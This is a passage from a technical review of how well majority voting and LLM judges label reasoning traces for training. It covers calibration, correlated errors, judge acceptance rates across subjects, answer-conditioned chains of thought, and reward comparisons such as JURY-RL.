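In other measurements, agreement predicts correctness better. *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning* (2025) calls built-in calibration a key advantage of self-consistency and relies on it for short-answer tasks such as competition mathematics and trivia. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, used AUROC to measure how well agreement ranks answers. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one (0.5 is chance). For two sizes of the open-weight model Qwen3, agreement among eight traces had an AUROC between 0.92 and 0.96 on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and between 0.81 and 0.89 on four other benchmarks.

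Agreement can rank answers well even when it is poorly calibrated. Filtering answers with a threshold requires only good ranking, but calibration matters for choosing the threshold. Someone who checks a few hundred answers by hand can find a good threshold even for an overconfident model, but it may not work for another model. Althoubi fitted a score combining agreement with five other signals on Google's Gemma 3 and applied it to the Olmo 3 models. Its calibration error there was 0.34, compared with 0.10 for a score fitted on Olmo itself.

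### What reasoning and reinforcement learning do to agreement

Modern reasoning models differ from PaLM in having gone through reinforcement learning, which could make them repeat themselves without making them more often right. Comparing two different models can't settle this, because they also differ in size and training data. Althoubi used the fact that Qwen3 can answer with or without a reasoning trace from the same weights, and measured how often two wrong answers to the same question coincide. If $n$ traces are wrong and $n_a$ of them give the wrong answer $a$, the *collision index* is

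$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}.$$

$C$ is 0 when eight wrong traces all give different answers and 1 when they all agree. Turning reasoning on raised the average $C$ in all ten combinations of model size and benchmark. For the 8-billion-parameter model, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51 on MATH-500 and from 0.65 to 0.77 on GPQA. The models were also right more often with reasoning on, so the averages with and without it cover different questions, but the increase remained when Althoubi kept only questions that the models got wrong at least twice in each mode.

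Concentrated errors make false majorities more likely on the questions a model finds hard, but reasoning reduces the number of such questions. The fraction on which fewer than half the traces were right fell from 37% to 14% on average. On those questions, the majority answer was correct 9.8% of the time for reasoning models and 14.4% for the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Voting achieved about a quarter of the available improvement on MATH-500 in both groups. For someone making labels, reasoning gives more correct majorities, but makes a wrong majority harder to recognise by its low share. Agreement ranked answers slightly worse with reasoning on in all four comparisons, for instance 0.81 against 0.87 for the smaller model outside MATH-500.

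This experiment isolates the effect of writing a trace, since both modes had the same training. Evidence on the effect of training is less direct. *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) cites work by Zhou and colleagues in which reinforcement learning worsened calibration and later supervised fine-tuning restored it. Ding suggests that training on human preferences concentrates a model's probability on one answer faster than it improves the answer, but did not test that explanation. It is reasonable to expect a reinforcement-trained model's answers to agree more than their accuracy warrants, though how much more is uncertain. A direct test would compare vote shares from the same model before and after the training.

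### Raising the threshold

Nair-Kanneganti, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing LLM Response Trustworthiness Using Voting Ensembles*, varied the threshold from accepting any leading answer to demanding unanimity. Their account of why this works starts from two properties of a question, measured for a particular model. *Deceptiveness*, $\delta$, is the pull of the most tempting wrong answer. *Bewilderment*, $\eta$, is the tendency to scatter over all the others. A trace gives

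- the right answer with probability $(1-\eta)(1-\delta)$,
- the tempting wrong answer with probability $(1-\eta)\delta$,
- some other wrong answer with probability $\eta$.

A threshold on the leading answer's vote share removes questions on which answers scatter. With $\eta = 0.6$ and $\delta = 0.2$, the right answer leads with a share of only 0.32, so a threshold of one half leaves the question unlabelled. With $\eta = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.9$, the tempting wrong answer has a share of about 0.86, so it passes the threshold and becomes the label. A higher threshold should therefore help most where mistakes scatter.

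There are many ways to make a mistake in a long multiplication, and most of them lead to different wrong answers. Llama 3 70B did multiplications without showing its work, and a vote over 50 runs chose each answer. As the agreement threshold rose, the precision of accepted answers went from 61% to 88%. For expressions with several operations, it went from 48% to 65%. When the model could show its work, it solved much harder problems, and stricter thresholds still helped.

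In the second test, the smaller Llama 3 8B had to extract three facts from each of 500 notes from heart operations. Precision rose from 94% to 98% for the heart's ejection fraction, from 85% to 94% for the severity of mitral valve narrowing, and from 70% to 93% for the severity of mitral valve leakage.

Nair-Kanneganti and colleagues call the loss of coverage relatively modest, but their numbers imply a minimum loss. Raising a threshold can't add correct answers. If at most 61 of every 100 multiplications had a correct majority to begin with, and 88% of the accepted answers were correct at the end, then at most 61/0.88 ≈ 69 were accepted and at least 31 went without a label. For the leaking valve, where voting without a threshold was right 74% of the time, the same calculation gives a loss of at least 20 in 100. Losses of this size may be acceptable for a training set, but they would be a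 problem for a hospital that needs an entry for every patient.

### False majorities on hard questions

In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026) report that the majority answer is wrong far more often on harder problems, based on tests with MATH-500, AMC competition problems and AIME 2024. For the GPT-4.1 models in Ding's audit, the majority was wrong on 42% to 60% of GPQA questions, depending on the model and prompt, and on 56% to 83% of AIME problems. A trainer who used such a vote on AIME without an agreement threshold would reward wrong answers on most questions. Stronger models do far better on these benchmarks, but people without an answer key usually need labels for questions near the limit of what their model can do.

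Voting can raise average accuracy while lowering the chance of a right answer on most questions. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, compared a vote with a single trace on each of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions. Voting raised a small Qwen model's average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% but lowered its chance of a right answer on 57% of the questions. For a small Llama model, average accuracy rose from 27.3% to 31.3%, while the chance of a right answer fell on 66% of the questions. As the theory predicts, voting hurts when the model's most common answer is wrong, but a minority of large gains, including one of 70 percentage points, can outweigh many small losses. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) reproduces the result with questions sorted by difficulty, finding that voting helps on the easy ones and is neutral or harmful on the hardest.

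When the majority is wrong, the right answer is often missing from the sample. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026), three models answered the same 150 questions 16 times each, and the majority was right in 78.4% of cases. The right answer appeared but lost the vote in another 9.3%, and no trace was correct in the remaining 12.3%. A perfect judge could mark the correct traces right where the vote had missed them. Where no trace was correct, it would reject them all, while a vote with no threshold would mark some wrong traces right.

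### Errors that every trace repeats

No agreement threshold can catch a wrong answer that every trace gives. In *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025), Tan, Sun and colleagues called an error *self-consistent* if all 15 sampled answers to a question were wrong and meant the same thing as the model's most probable answer. They counted such errors on a set of science questions, using Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and Llama models with 1 to 70 billion. Larger models made markedly fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more.

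If that holds generally, the labels from a unanimity rule improve only slowly with scale. Suppose 5% of questions always end in a unanimous wrong answer, while the fraction with a unanimous right one grows from 50% to 80%. Label precision then rises only from 91% to 94%, while coverage rises from 55% to 85%, so the larger model's main advantage is that it labels more questions. However, these were ordinary instruction-following models answering science questions, and Althoubi's results suggest that reasoning makes hard questions rarer and errors more alike.

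Taking votes from different models might stop one model's repeated mistake from winning the majority, unless the other models make it too. In an exploratory check, Ding compared GPT-4.1 models with three of Anthropic's Claude models. The two smaller Claude models chose the same wrong options as GPT more often than chance would explain. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compares groups of models selected for diversity with equally capable groups. The diverse groups produced fewer wrong majority answers on all ten benchmarks, but the effect was small on most. On MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, they gave 9.0 wrong answers per 100 questions instead of 9.9. The largest reduction, 4.3 per 100, was on the very difficult Humanity's Last Exam, mostly because the diverse groups left 5.5 more questions per 100 unanswered. They also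 gave 1.2 fewer correct answers per 100 on that exam. Mixing models thus reduces shared errors but does not eliminate them. Neither study establishes whether models share fewer errors as they improve.

### Regenerating the end of a trace

A majority vote uses only each trace's final answer. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* also cuts each trace after three quarters of its length, has the model write a new ending, and gives the original answer more weight if the new ending reaches it again. On difficult science problems, the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B reproduced right answers 66% of the time and wrong ones 22% of the time. On AIME 2025, the figures were 96% and 62%. Models reproduced right answers more often than wrong ones in all 20 combinations of model and benchmark, though for one small model the rates were close, at 45% and 38%.

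Some of this gap adds no information beyond the count. A new ending is another sample from the model, so common answers reappear more often than rare ones, and the right answer is often the most common. The simplest version weights each answer in proportion to how often it appears in the pair, which is equivalent to a majority vote over the old and new endings together. Other versions give extra weight to an answer that appears twice.

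The paper also proves that, with two possible answers, the weighted vote can recover a right answer that only a minority of traces reach, provided that right answers are more stable than wrong ones on that question. If every cut came at a fixed number of tokens, the more common answer would always be the more stable, because the old and new endings would be interchangeable draws. The actual cut depends on the length of the finished trace, which leaves some room for the theorem to apply, and questions with many scattered wrong answers leave more room.

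The signal is moderately informative. It had the best AUROC for separating right from wrong traces on the same question, typically about 0.7, in 15 of the 20 combinations. Its clearest benefit is that the weighted vote reached the accuracy at which ordinary voting levels off with a median of 4.6 times fewer tokens, including those spent on new endings. This saving is useful to someone labelling thousands of questions, but it does not show that fewer majorities are wrong.

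### Confidence

Other measures of confidence include a percentage the model states, the probability it assigns to "True" when asked whether its answer is correct (P(True)), and the probabilities of the tokens in the trace. In the prefix-consistency experiments, stated percentages had an AUROC between 0.44 and 0.61, hardly better than guessing. P(True) ranged from 0.44 to 0.72, and *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* reports 0.47 for its own setup. Token probabilities predicted correctness well for some models and badly for others. For Ministral 3 14B, traces with higher token probabilities were more often wrong.

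Weighting votes by such signals has added almost nothing. In 2022, Wang and colleagues weighted PaLM's traces by their length-adjusted probability and got 74.1% on GSM8K, against 74.4% for a plain count. Althoubi tested seven weighting methods on eight models and five benchmarks, and none of the 280 combinations was significantly better than plain voting after correction for the number of tests. Weighted and plain votes chose the same answer 98.5% of the time, so even an excellent signal could have improved accuracy only slightly. Althoubi's experiments also used only eight traces per question.

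Confidence might still help to decide which *questions* to label, a separate task from choosing between traces on one question. In Althoubi's data, for example, short traces strongly predicted right answers on open-ended mathematics, with an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.97 across all traces. Much of that comes from easy questions having short traces, so it is little evidence that length can show which of two competing answers to the same question is right. Length also weakened more than the other signals when Althoubi moved from MATH-500 to other benchmarks. Ding combined vote share, stated confidence and P(True) on 50 GPQA questions. The combination ranked the questions no better than vote share alone, but its calibration error was 0.13 instead of 0.30.

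## How accurately a teacher model grades reasoning

A teacher model can label traces correctly where a majority vote fails, but how often it does so depends on how often it accepts correct traces and how often it accepts incorrect ones. Some published tests measure performance on an easier task than labelling single traces.

### What a grade looks like

In the simplest form of grading, the judge writes an explanation that ends with "True" or "False". The judge can also give a score, usually from 1 to 10, or use a rubric of weighted criteria. Shen and colleagues had GPT-5.6 write a rubric for AIME competition problems. It has 20 points, with five for the correct answer, five for valid reasoning, and the rest for qualities such as completeness and putting the reasoning before the conclusion. The judge combines these into one score.

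Checking several criteria in one call takes less compute than checking each one separately, but it can make a judge less accurate. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) measured this loss in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, using a benchmark of 2,458 cases. Each case has a long research report or coding log from an AI agent, one requirement, and a human verdict on whether the output meets it. On the coding logs, which average 49,000 tokens, all six judges became less accurate when one call covered four or five requirements, often by more than ten points.

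The grade that takes the least compute is the probability of "Yes" against "No" on a single token, computed with the formula of Shen and colleagues given earlier. The formula depends on the sharpness $\tau$ and the cutoff $a$, below which a score becomes zero. Shen and colleagues set $\tau = 1$ and $a = 0.35$ for school mathematics, and $\tau = 0.5$ and $a = 0.1$ for AIME. If the judge gives "Yes" twice the probability of "No", the score is 0.67 with the first settings and 0.8 with the second, because halving $\tau$ squares the odds. As shares of the combined probability of "Yes" and "No", the two cutoffs correspond to 0.35 and 0.25 for "Yes". Both are below 0.5, so a trace that the judge rates as more likely wrong than right can still earn a reward.

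A judge that grades this way can also abstain. *Scaling LLM Reasoning from Minimal Labels* trains a small verifier on 200 problems with known answers to write "true" or "false" after a trace. On 100,000 unlabelled problems, the researchers kept a trace only if the verdict was "true" and the entropy of the verifier's next-token probabilities was low enough. That left 2,911 traces, a coverage of about 3%.

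### Picking the right trace from a pair

To choose a judge, Shen and colleagues took one right and one wrong trace for the same question, both written by the student, and had each candidate judge score them separately. The judge succeeded if the right trace got the higher score. They used 200 questions from GSM8K, 200 from SVAMP (another set of school word problems) and 78 from AIME. The school-level traces were short Python programs, which the judge read without running them. With Qwen3-8B as the judge, the success rates were as follows:

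| Form of grade | Sees a reference solution | GSM8K | SVAMP | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "Yes" | no | 88.0% | 93.0% | 91.0% |
| Rubric, merged into one score | no | 74.5% | 82.0% | 89.7% |
| Average token probability | no | 81.5% | 79.0% | 93.6% |
| Score from 1 to 10 | yes | 86.5% | 87.5% | 97.4% |

The third row scores a trace by how probable its words would be if the judge were writing it, without asking for a verdict. This worked well for Qwen3-8B but badly for Gemma 3 12B, which picked the right trace in only 49.5% of GSM8K pairs and 37.2% of AIME pairs. The "Yes" probability was more consistent, with success rates between 82% and 95% for every judge and dataset. Ties probably explain part of its lead over the whole-number scores, since a tie counts as a failure and two traces can easily both get an 8.

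Picking the right trace from a pair is easier than grading a single trace. Suppose a judge scores the right trace 0.9 and the wrong one 0.8 on an easy question, then scores the right trace 0.3 and the wrong one 0.2 on a hard question. It ranks both pairs correctly, but no single cutoff accepts both right traces and rejects both wrong ones.

The difference is large even without such shifts between questions. If the scores of right and wrong traces follow two bell curves of equal width, a judge that picks the right trace in 88% of pairs can accept about 80% of right traces and reject about 80% of wrong ones, using a cutoff that treats both kinds of error equally. On hard questions where one trace in five is right, only half of the traces it accepts would be correct.

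The pair test is still the right one for some uses. GRPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm described earlier, subtracts the group's average reward, so a judge that scores every trace on a question too high does no harm if it still ranks them properly. But the test doesn't cover groups in which every trace is wrong. In those groups, GRPO's division by the standard deviation turns small differences between bad traces into full-sized rewards and penalties. The cutoff in the formula helps here, because if every score falls below it, all the rewards are zero and the group has no effect on the model.

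The AIME pairs also leave out the hardest problems. For each problem, Shen and colleagues needed at least two correct traces and one wrong one from the student, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, so the test included only problems the student could sometimes solve.

### Grading without a reference answer

On AIME, a reference solution improved weak judges most. Gemma 3 12B picked the right trace in 84.6% of pairs using only its "Yes" probability, and in 96.2% when it gave a score from 1 to 10 with a reference solution. Qwen3-8B improved from 91.0% to 97.4%. The newer Qwen3.5-9B hardly changed, from 94.9% to 95.0%. Each pair accounts for 1.3 percentage points, so Qwen3-8B's gain equals five problems.

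These comparisons change both the reference and the form of the grade, so they don't isolate what the reference adds. On school mathematics, all three judges did worse with the reference and the ten-point scale than with the "Yes" probability and no reference. They may already have graded school arithmetic well without a reference, while ties on the ten-point scale lowered their scores. Shen and colleagues did not test the ten-point scale without a reference, because earlier work had found it to be a poor reward signal.

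The AIME references were other solutions by the student that were correct according to the answer key. Someone without a key could use a trace that reached the majority answer, but if that answer were wrong, the reference would mislead the judge too.

It is harder to settle whether a judge can grade a question that it can't answer. One comparison suggests that reading a solution can give the judge something it lacks. When Shen and colleagues had Qwen3-8B answer GSM8K-style problems immediately, without any working, 49% of its answers matched the dataset's own, somewhat unreliable labels. The same model, also without any working, picked the right trace in 88% of GSM8K pairs. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because guessing would get 50% of the pairs right. Qwen3-8B can also solve most school problems when allowed to reason first, so this is evidence about grading with little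 computation and doesn't show how well a judge grades questions beyond its ability.

On such questions, the judge's errors depend largely on how it grades. Suppose it solves each problem itself, gets 60% right, and accepts only traces that agree with its own answer. It then accepts 60% of correct traces and rejects the other 40%. It accepts a wrong trace only when it has made the same mistake, which might happen on half of the questions it gets wrong, or 20% of all questions. A judge that only checks whether each step looks plausible would tend to make the opposite error, rejecting fewer correct traces but accepting more wrong ones that read well.

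### Grading one trace at a time

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured both rates directly on multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro. Gemma 4 31B and Mistral Large judged traces from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Each judge saw the question and the whole trace except for the letter of the final answer. It had to reason about the problem first, then decide whether the trace's reasoning was accurate and sufficient to reach the correct answer. Fiedler compared these verdicts with whether the hidden letter was correct, though a trace could still mention its answer earlier on.

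| Subject | Traces by | Gemma 4 31B accepts: right | wrong | Mistral Large accepts: right | wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Gemma 3 | 88% | 24% | 89% | 49% |
| Maths | Qwen 2.5 | 92% | 25% | 95% | 43% |
| Biology | Gemma 3 | 75% | 57% | 75% | 65% |
| Biology | Qwen 2.5 | 98% | 45% | 99% | 61% |
| Law | Gemma 3 | 77% | 38% | 86% | 72% |
| Law | Qwen 2.5 | 85% | 36% | 84% | 66% |
| Engineering | Gemma 3 | 48% | 11% | 71% | 36% |
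| Engineering | Qwen 2.5 | 51% | 9% | 65% | 20% |

About 74% of all the maths traces were right. From these rates, the precision formula gives 91% as the share of right traces among those Gemma 4 31B accepts, and about 85% among those Mistral Large accepts. In biology, 77% of Gemma 3's traces were right. Keeping only those Mistral Large accepts would raise that share to just 79% and discard a quarter of the right traces.

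Whether a teacher model more often rejects right traces or accepts wrong ones varies by subject, and the same model can be strict in one subject and lenient in another. In engineering, Gemma 4 31B rejected about nine in ten wrong traces but also half of the right ones, much like the hypothetical judge that compares each trace with its own solution. In law and biology, Mistral Large accepted most traces, right or wrong.

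Some of these errors may come from flawed reasoning in the traces. A student can choose the right letter after reasoning that doesn't support it, and a judge that never sees the letter is then correct to reject the trace. Both judges rejected about a quarter of Gemma 3's biology traces that reached the right answer, but at most 3% of Qwen 2.5's. Two judges from different companies are unlikely to share that pattern by accident, so Gemma 3's biology reasoning probably has gaps. These rejections still count as errors for anyone who needs labels that match the answer key.

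Both judges are also modest models by current standards. A stronger teacher would presumably do better, at least in mathematics.

The table also matters to anyone who uses a judge to estimate a model's accuracy. If $\theta$ is the true accuracy, the judge accepts a fraction $\theta t + (1-\theta) f$ of the traces, where $t$ and $f$ are again its rates of accepting right and wrong ones. In biology, Gemma 3 was right on 76.6% of the test questions and Qwen 2.5 on 71.8%, but the judge Gemma 4 31B accepted 66.7% of Gemma 3's traces and 78.2% of Qwen's. Mistral Large, also acting as a judge, accepted a larger share of Qwen's traces too.

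Solving for $\theta$ gives a standard correction,

$$\theta = \frac{\text{fraction accepted} - f}{t-f},$$

but it needs $t$ and $f$ from traces that someone has checked, and they must be the right traces. When Fiedler corrected Gemma 3's biology score with error rates measured on Qwen's traces, the estimate fell to 42% with one judge and 24% with the other. The small denominator makes this worse. For Gemma 3's biology traces, $t-f$ is 0.18 with Gemma 4 31B, so an error of one point in the fraction accepted becomes more than five points in the estimate.

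A method called PPI++ did much better. It starts with the model's accuracy on a hand-checked sample of its answers, then adjusts that figure by the difference between the judge's acceptance rates on the sample and on the remaining answers. The adjustment gets less weight when the judge is poor. Its estimates of Gemma 3's accuracy were about 80%. For any correction, the hand-checked answers should come from the student model and subject that need labels.

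### Favour towards similar models

A judge might be lenient with models from its own family because their phrasing and habits resemble its own. Fiedler's experiment allows a small check: Gemma 4 31B and Mistral Large, which is unrelated to either student, graded the same traces by Gemma 3 and Qwen. In biology, Gemma 4 31B's acceptance rate for right traces was 23 percentage points lower for Gemma 3 than for Qwen, and Mistral Large's was 24 points lower. With wrong biology traces, Gemma 4 31B was 12 points more lenient towards Gemma 3 than towards Qwen, compared with 5 for Mistral Large. With wrong engineering traces, Mistral Large was 16 points more lenient towards Gemma 3, compared with 2 for Gemma 4 31B. These results don't suggest consistent family favouritism, but one family and two students are too few to rule it out.

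Shared mistakes are a greater concern for labelling, because even an impartial teacher will approve an error it would make itself. Judges also make systematic errors of their own, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) points out, and superficial features of a response can sway them.

### Asking the same judge again

Whether repeated grading helps depends on how much a judge's errors vary from call to call. Rautenberg and Schippkus could not measure this because their judge was simulated. Peng and colleagues tested repeated grading with real judges by taking the majority of up to nine verdicts on a fifth of their benchmark. They scored judges by balanced accuracy, which averages a judge's accuracy on requirements the output met and its accuracy on those the output didn't meet. On the research reports, nine verdicts raised every judge's score by less than one point. On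 the coding logs, five of the six judges gained between 0.6 and 4.0 points, mostly within the first three to five verdicts, while the sixth, GPT-OSS-120B, lost 3.6 points.

They looked into that loss by sorting the coding items according to how often GPT-OSS-120B had been right in its nine calls. On 80.2% of the items it was right more than half the time, and there voting took its accuracy close to 100%. On the other 19.8%, accuracy fell as votes were added:

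| Verdicts in the majority | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, on items it usually gets wrong | 10.5% | 6.5% | 4.4% | 2.4% | 0% |

The final zero is true by definition, since the same nine calls determined which items are in the group. The group's size and the 10.5% show that, on nearly a fifth of the items, the judge gave the wrong verdict in about eight calls out of nine. If each call had an independent 80% chance of being right on every item, only about 2% of the items would be in this group. Repeating the call therefore doesn't remove most of this judge's errors, as in the pessimistic case of the earlier calculation.

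The 3.6-point loss is uncertain. If the subset has the same proportions as the full benchmark, it contains only about 30 coding items where the output failed the requirement. Together these items count for half the score, so a few changed verdicts could move the score by several points.

Changing the prompt or the judge can matter more than repeating the call. Telling the judge to be strict raised Qwen3.5-27B's score on the coding logs by 11.8 points and lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. The errors made by Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by an average of only 16% on the reports and 21% on the coding logs. Grading again with another company's model should therefore catch errors that a second call to the same model would repeat.

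The best of these judges scored 94.7 on the reports and 89.4 on the coding logs, about level with the human annotators, who averaged 94.5 and 90.5 against the final labels. But checking whether a log meets a stated requirement is a different task from checking whether a mathematical argument is sound, so the scores are weak evidence of how accurate a reference-free judge is on hard problems.

### Right answers reached by bad reasoning

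The main argument for using a teacher model is that a majority vote over final answers can't distinguish sound reasoning from flawed reasoning that reaches the right answer. In *Self-Training Large Language Models with Confident Reasoning*, Jang, Jang and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's o4-mini grade Llama 3.1 8B's reasoning separately from its answers. On ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, 84.5% of the answers were correct, but o4-mini judged only 79.2% of the reasoning correct. In one example, a model correctly answers that water freezes at 0°C, but rejects the option of 32°C by claiming that 32 is the boiling point in Fahrenheit.

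On GSM8K the two figures were identical, at 84.2%. A question that requires a number leaves less room for harmless mistakes than one where the model comments on four options. It is also possible that o4-mini based its grades only on the final number. No human checked those grades, so the evidence that these flaws exist comes from a model judge.

Training on correct answers alone made the problem worse. After Jang and colleagues trained the model to prefer traces with the right answer on ARC-Challenge, 87.4% of its answers and 73.6% of its reasoning traces were correct. So o4-mini marked the reasoning wrong for at least 16% of the right answers. In a second run, they also rewarded traces whose reasoning the model rated as correct, measured by P(True). Correct answers rose slightly, to 88.3%, and correct reasoning rose to 81.9%. The model's ratings of its own reasoning were therefore useful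 for choosing among traces with right answers, even though it was a weak judge.

The same signal worked less well when used only as a filter. Using P(True) to choose one of eight traces from the original model raised answer accuracy by 2.5 points and reasoning accuracy by 2.0. The gap between them didn't narrow, so filtering gave more right answers without favouring those reached by sound reasoning.

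Stronger judges miss many flaws too. In Fiedler's maths questions, a trace with a wrong answer must contain a mistake, unless the student only picked the wrong letter at the end. Gemma 4 31B approved about a quarter of these traces and Mistral Large nearly half. There is no reason to expect judges to be better at catching mistakes that leave the answer intact. Peng and colleagues read through the errors of frontier judges and found two common kinds: accepting partial evidence as complete, and rejecting good work for lacking something that the requirement never mentioned. Asking a judge for more rigour may mostly produce more errors of the second kind.

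Some traces are harmful to train on even though they contain no mistake for a judge to find. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, had Qwen3-8B write traces for 935 mathematics problems, once seeing only the problem and once also seeing the correct answer and a request for reasoning that arrives at it. They kept only traces with correct answers and fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each set. The copy trained on problem-only traces scored 95.1% on MATH-500, within noise of the model's score before training, while the other copy scored 78.9%. On AIME problems, they scored 71.7% and 44.4%, respectively.

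Length was not the cause, since cutting the first set of traces to the length of the second left the score at 95.0%. The instruction mattered more than whether the prompt showed the answer. When the prompt showed the answer but told the model to derive the result first, the trained copy scored 90.7%.

The damage came mainly from traces that state the answer near the beginning and then argue towards it. A copy trained only on those traces scored 64.2%. Deleting the line where each trace first gives the answer, typically 1.4% of the text, raised the score to 88.8%.

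Because these traces reach the right answer by plausible steps, a judge asked whether they are correct should accept them. To reject them, it would have to check something else, such as whether the trace derives its answer or only defends it. The AIME rubric of Shen and colleagues comes close to this check by giving three points for reasoning that comes before the conclusion, but Lee and colleagues did not try any judge on their traces. A simple program that discards traces with an early answer recovered part of the lost performance. The copy trained on the remaining traces scored 86.2%, still 8.6 points below one trained on traces written without the answer for the same problems.

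Traces that a student writes before anyone labels them avoid this fault, whether a vote or a judge labels them. The fault can still enter later if a trainer fills a gap in the training set by showing the model an accepted answer and asking for a new explanation. Lee and colleagues did this only for problems that the model had failed to solve. Adding the new traces lowered its MATH-500 score by 4.0 points, although every one of them ended in the correct answer.

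## Training experiments that compare the two kinds of label

Most trainers care about label precision only because they want a better student model. They can test for that without auditing the labels, by training copies of one model on the same questions with different labels and comparing the copies on tests that have an answer key.

### One set of problems, several kinds of reward

Chen and colleagues made the most direct comparison of this kind. They trained three models with GRPO on 7,500 competition problems from the MATH dataset, sampling eight traces per problem and going through the set six times. Only the reward differed between runs. In one run, a trace earned its reward by matching the majority answer among the eight traces for that problem. In another, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct graded each trace. In a third, a trace had to match the single answer that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct gave to the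 problem. A fourth run used the true answers.

Their own method, JURY-RL, adds a formal proof to the vote. One model translates the problem and the winning answer into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. A second model checks that the translation is faithful, and a third tries up to 16 times to prove it. If an attempt succeeds, every trace with the winning answer receives the reward. If none does, a fallback rule withholds the reward from those traces.

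These are the average scores over nine benchmarks, five in mathematics, two in programming, and one each in instruction-following and general knowledge:

| Reward | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.95 | 28.01 | 29.48 |
| Majority vote | 32.64 | 30.92 | 41.42 |
| Judge's verdict | 33.98 | 30.88 | 41.61 |
| Teacher's answer | 35.13 | 32.00 | 41.82 |
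| JURY-RL | 35.40 | 31.85 | 43.90 |
| True answer | 35.56 | 31.53 | 43.90 |

Training on the judge's verdicts gave a higher average score than training on votes by 1.3 points for the smallest model, and the averages were almost equal for the others. These gaps depend partly on subjects outside the training set. For Qwen2.5-7B, the copy trained on votes scored 7.8 points higher on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, while the copy trained on verdicts scored 4.8 points higher on MMLU-Pro. Either difference moves the average by more than the 0.2-point gap between the two copies' averages.

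On the five mathematics benchmarks, the teacher's verdicts beat the majority votes by 2.4 points for Qwen3 and 0.7 for Qwen2.5, and tied with them for Llama. The teacher's answers beat its verdicts by about 1.8 points on each of the three models, and beat the votes by 1.8 to 4.2 points. Chen and colleagues don't report repeating any training run, so a lead of one or two points on a single model means little, though a similar lead on all three is more convincing.

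The teacher also needs to write only 7,500 answers, while a judge that read every trace would grade 360,000 traces over the six passes, or somewhat fewer if the software reused the judge's grades for repeated answers.

The vote looks better if the student gets several tries at each problem. Chen and colleagues counted a problem as solved if at least one of 4 to 16 attempts was right, depending on the benchmark. On this measure, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 56.8% before training, 61.5% after training on votes, and 54.0% after training on the judge's verdicts. Training on votes also scored 2.2 points higher for Qwen3, but 3.7 points lower for Llama. The judge's rewards therefore made Qwen2.5-7B more reliable on a single attempt but reduced the share of problems it solved when given several.

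### How accurate those labels were

According to the true answers to the training problems, 75.9% of the answers the judge accepted were right, and it accepted 96.1% of the right ones. Chen and colleagues don't say whether these figures are for individual traces or for one majority answer per problem. They describe a judge that grades every trace, but in their timing test it graded only the most common answer.

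The distinction matters because precision depends on $\pi$, the fraction of graded answers that are right. With $P$ for precision and $t$ for the true-positive rate, the earlier formula gives a false-positive rate of

$$f = t\cdot\frac{1-P}{P}\cdot\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}.$$

Qwen2.5-7B's majority answers were right 50.9% of the time before training and 67.9% late in a JURY-RL run. If the judge graded these answers, its false-positive rate would be 32% before training and 65% late in the run. A judge with 76% precision can therefore approve most wrong answers, if enough of the answers it grades are right.

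The same paper reports that the judge is 87.2% accurate on MATH-500 when it takes the majority of four verdicts. The judge's accuracy in that test equals its true-positive rate, and its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, is exactly what 100% precision would produce. Every answer in the test must therefore have been correct, so the 87.2% figure contains no information about false positives.

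On the training problems, the Lean pipeline's precision (84.5%) was higher than the judge's, but its recall (88.0%) was lower. Lean does not accept invalid proofs, so the pipeline's errors must come from earlier steps, where the model can prove a statement that differs slightly from the original problem. On MATH-500, about one in eight translations that passed the consistency check was unfaithful.

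One of the judge's mistakes was on a problem that asks for the maximum of $xy(72-3x-4y)$, where $x$ and $y$ are positive and $3x+4y<72$. The student correctly answered 1152, which is reached at $x=8$ and $y=6$. The judge tried to solve the problem itself, assumed that $x$ and $y$ must be equal, and wrongly rejected the answer. The Lean pipeline proved the answer correct.

Other measurements on Qwen2.5-7B suggest why the judge gained so little over the vote. Before training, the majority answer was wrong on 49.1% of the problems. On 41.5% of all problems, none of the eight traces was correct, so even a perfect judge could have found correct traces that the vote missed on only the remaining 7.6%. Its main advantage would have been to reward nothing on the 41.5%, where the vote rewarded a wrong answer.

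Checking more candidate answers didn't help either. When Chen and colleagues had the Lean pipeline check the two or three most common answers instead of only the most common one, accuracy on 5,000 other MATH problems still levelled off at about 72%.

Wrong majority votes did surprisingly little harm. The votes were initially wrong on almost half of the problems, but training on them still gave Qwen2.5-7B 72% of the improvement in mathematics that it got from training on the true answers.

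### Grading traces on grade-school mathematics

Shen and colleagues trained much smaller students and compared a judge with other kinds of label, but not with a majority vote. Their main student, Galactica-125M, has 125 million parameters and writes short Python programs to solve word problems. The judge is again Qwen3-8B, which scores each program by the probabilities it assigns to "Yes" and "No".

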